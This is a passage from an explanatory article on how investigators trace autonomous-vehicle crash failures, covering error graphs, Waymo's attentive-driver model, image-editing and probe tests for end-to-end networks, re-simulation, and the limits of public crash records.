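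- **Did prediction bring it closer?** A small error in a distant pedestrian's direction can become a predicted conflict in the car's lane a few seconds later.
- **Did the scene make it matter?** The same position error may be harmless on a straight road and put a bystander in the car's path on a bend.
- **Was it close enough?** An error leads to hard braking or a collision only if the real or predicted conflict is near the car.

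The first and third questions cover recovery, and the last two cover relevance to the decision. To show joint causes, the review draws the errors as a graph in which several errors can lead to one consequence. An investigator who draws a single chain could miss the combination of a late detection and a slow confirmation rule.

The graphs are qualitative. Two experts independently drew a graph for each attack, then compared them and settled their differences. This reduces individual mistakes but does not measure how often an error takes a given route. An investigator can therefore use the rules to decide what to replay first, but needs the replay to establish what happened. Applying the fourth rule and the last one strictly could also mislead the investigator. For example, a missed pedestrian 40 metres away requires no hard braking yet, but if the miss makes the car keep its speed, it may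 later have too little distance to stop.

### Comparison with an attentive driver

Even a complete trace does not show whether a human would have done better, which people ask after most crashes. Waymo addresses that question with NIEON, a model of a driver who is *non-impaired* with *eyes always on* the conflict. The 14 mph figure in Waymo's statement on the Santa Monica collision came from a model of this kind.

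The model assumes that drivers start to respond when events no longer fit their expectations. Its reaction time varies because people respond quickly to a sudden, obvious danger and more slowly to one that builds up gradually. To fit the timing, researchers study recordings of real crashes and near-crashes, mark when the surprising evidence began and when it became clear, and compare these times with when the driver responded. A second part of the model determines how the driver brakes or steers. The researchers then place this simulated driver in a reconstruction of the event, starting from the same position and speed as the automated car.

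Researchers can use the recordings to check the predicted timing against what real drivers did. Waymo has also run the model in reconstructed fatal crashes, and reported in 2022 that the model avoided 62.5 per cent of them and Waymo's software avoided 75 per cent. These figures compare the software with the model and are not evidence that the model matches human drivers.

The estimated impact speed in a single case can be very sensitive to the human driver's response delay. With the assumptions used earlier for Santa Monica, a delay of 0.4 seconds gives an impact at about 9 mph, and 0.6 seconds gives 14 mph. With a delay of 0.8 seconds, the driver hits the girl at the full 17 mph before the brakes act. A range of impact speeds would therefore be more informative than one figure.

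The model is a demanding standard because it assumes a driver who watches every conflict without interruption, which no real driver does. But it is lenient about speed, because it gives that driver the automated car's approach speed, as Koopman objected in the Santa Monica case.

The comparison can support a claim that the car responded faster than an attentive driver would have from the same starting point, but it cannot establish fault. A car may respond faster than any human and still have approached too fast, or respond more slowly in a crash that someone else caused. Fault also depends on traffic law and each person's obligations, which a model of reaction times does not include.

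### Systems without an object list

If an end-to-end network produces no object list, an investigator has no detector output to correct. The rules in *SoK* do not cover such systems. The investigator can still change the network's input, examine its internal activity or rerun it in a simulation of the street.

The most direct method is to edit the images. If the car braked near a pedestrian, the investigator can replace her in the images with the road behind her and run the network again. If the car no longer brakes, the braking depended on her or on something removed with her, such as her shadow. The edited patch may disturb the network, so the investigator should also cover an equal area elsewhere. If erasing the pedestrian stops the braking in 80 of 100 such events and covering pavement stops it in 15, the pedestrian's presence probably explains most of the braking, but not all 80 cases.

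Erasing the pedestrian is less informative when the car failed to brake, because the car will usually still not brake, whether the network missed her or detected her and treated her as harmless. Making her easier to see is more useful. If lighter clothing makes the car brake, poor visibility was probably part of the problem. If the car brakes only after the investigator moves her a metre further into the lane, the network may have predicted that she would stay out of the car's path.

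Researchers can also train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from the network's internal activity whether a pedestrian is present. If the probe detects the pedestrian in the frames before a crash, the network had information about the pedestrian, but this does not show that the information influenced the trajectory. To test that, researchers can alter the internal activity that the probe relies on and check whether the planned speed changes. If the probe detects nothing, that is weak evidence of a miss, because the network may store the information in a form that a simple classifier cannot detect.

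Even if an end-to-end system produces an object list, the list may have little influence on the driving. The same test therefore applies, which is to delete the pedestrian from the internal record and see whether the plan changes. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* gives a reason for caution because, with its learned planner, a better detection score did not indicate whether the decision had improved. The study scored recorded frames and did not trace individual failures, so it does not show how often a better detection would have prevented a collision.

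Closed-loop re-simulation addresses that last problem. Software builds a three-dimensional model of the street from the recorded camera and lidar data, then generates the images that the camera would have captured if the car had taken a different course. The network can then respond to the effects of its own earlier braking. But the software has to invent parts of the street that no sensor recorded, such as the space behind a parked van, and a blurred or distorted pedestrian in the generated images may be harder for the network to recognise than the real one was. The investigator should first re-create the original drive and confirm that the network behaves as it did on the road.

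### What outsiders can check

All these methods need data that companies usually hold. US rules require companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and Level 2 systems to NHTSA, but a crash report is not a log of what the software detected and planned. The US rule on crash recorders covers measurements such as speed and brake use in the seconds before a crash. It does not require a record of the objects the software detected.

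| Available record | What an outsider can establish |
|---|---|
| Street-camera video | Roughly when the pedestrian emerged and the car slowed |
| Crash recorder | Speed and brake use before impact |
| Synchronised video and crash recorder | The total response delay |
| Detections, tracks and plans | Which stage was late or wrong |
| The software and its full input | Whether correcting that stage changes the braking |

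The public can trace some of the crashes described earlier much further down this table than others. The NTSB published enough about the Tempe crash to show which stage was wrong at each moment. Cruise's filing on the San Francisco crash contained detailed timing despite its redactions. The public has no such record for the fatal Tesla crash in Arizona.

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this material private, since it can include trade secrets and images of bystanders. A regulator can examine it in confidence, as NHTSA can with the synchronised video and planned paths it requested from Waymo. The public then has to rely on the regulator's findings, which may take years or leave out the details needed to repeat the analysis.

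A company could make its claims easier to check without releasing its software. For Santa Monica, Waymo would need to publish the distance at which the girl first became visible, the times when the taxi first detected her and first braked, and the response time it assumed for the human driver. Anyone could then recalculate both impact speeds and see how much they depend on how fast the taxi approached the queue.
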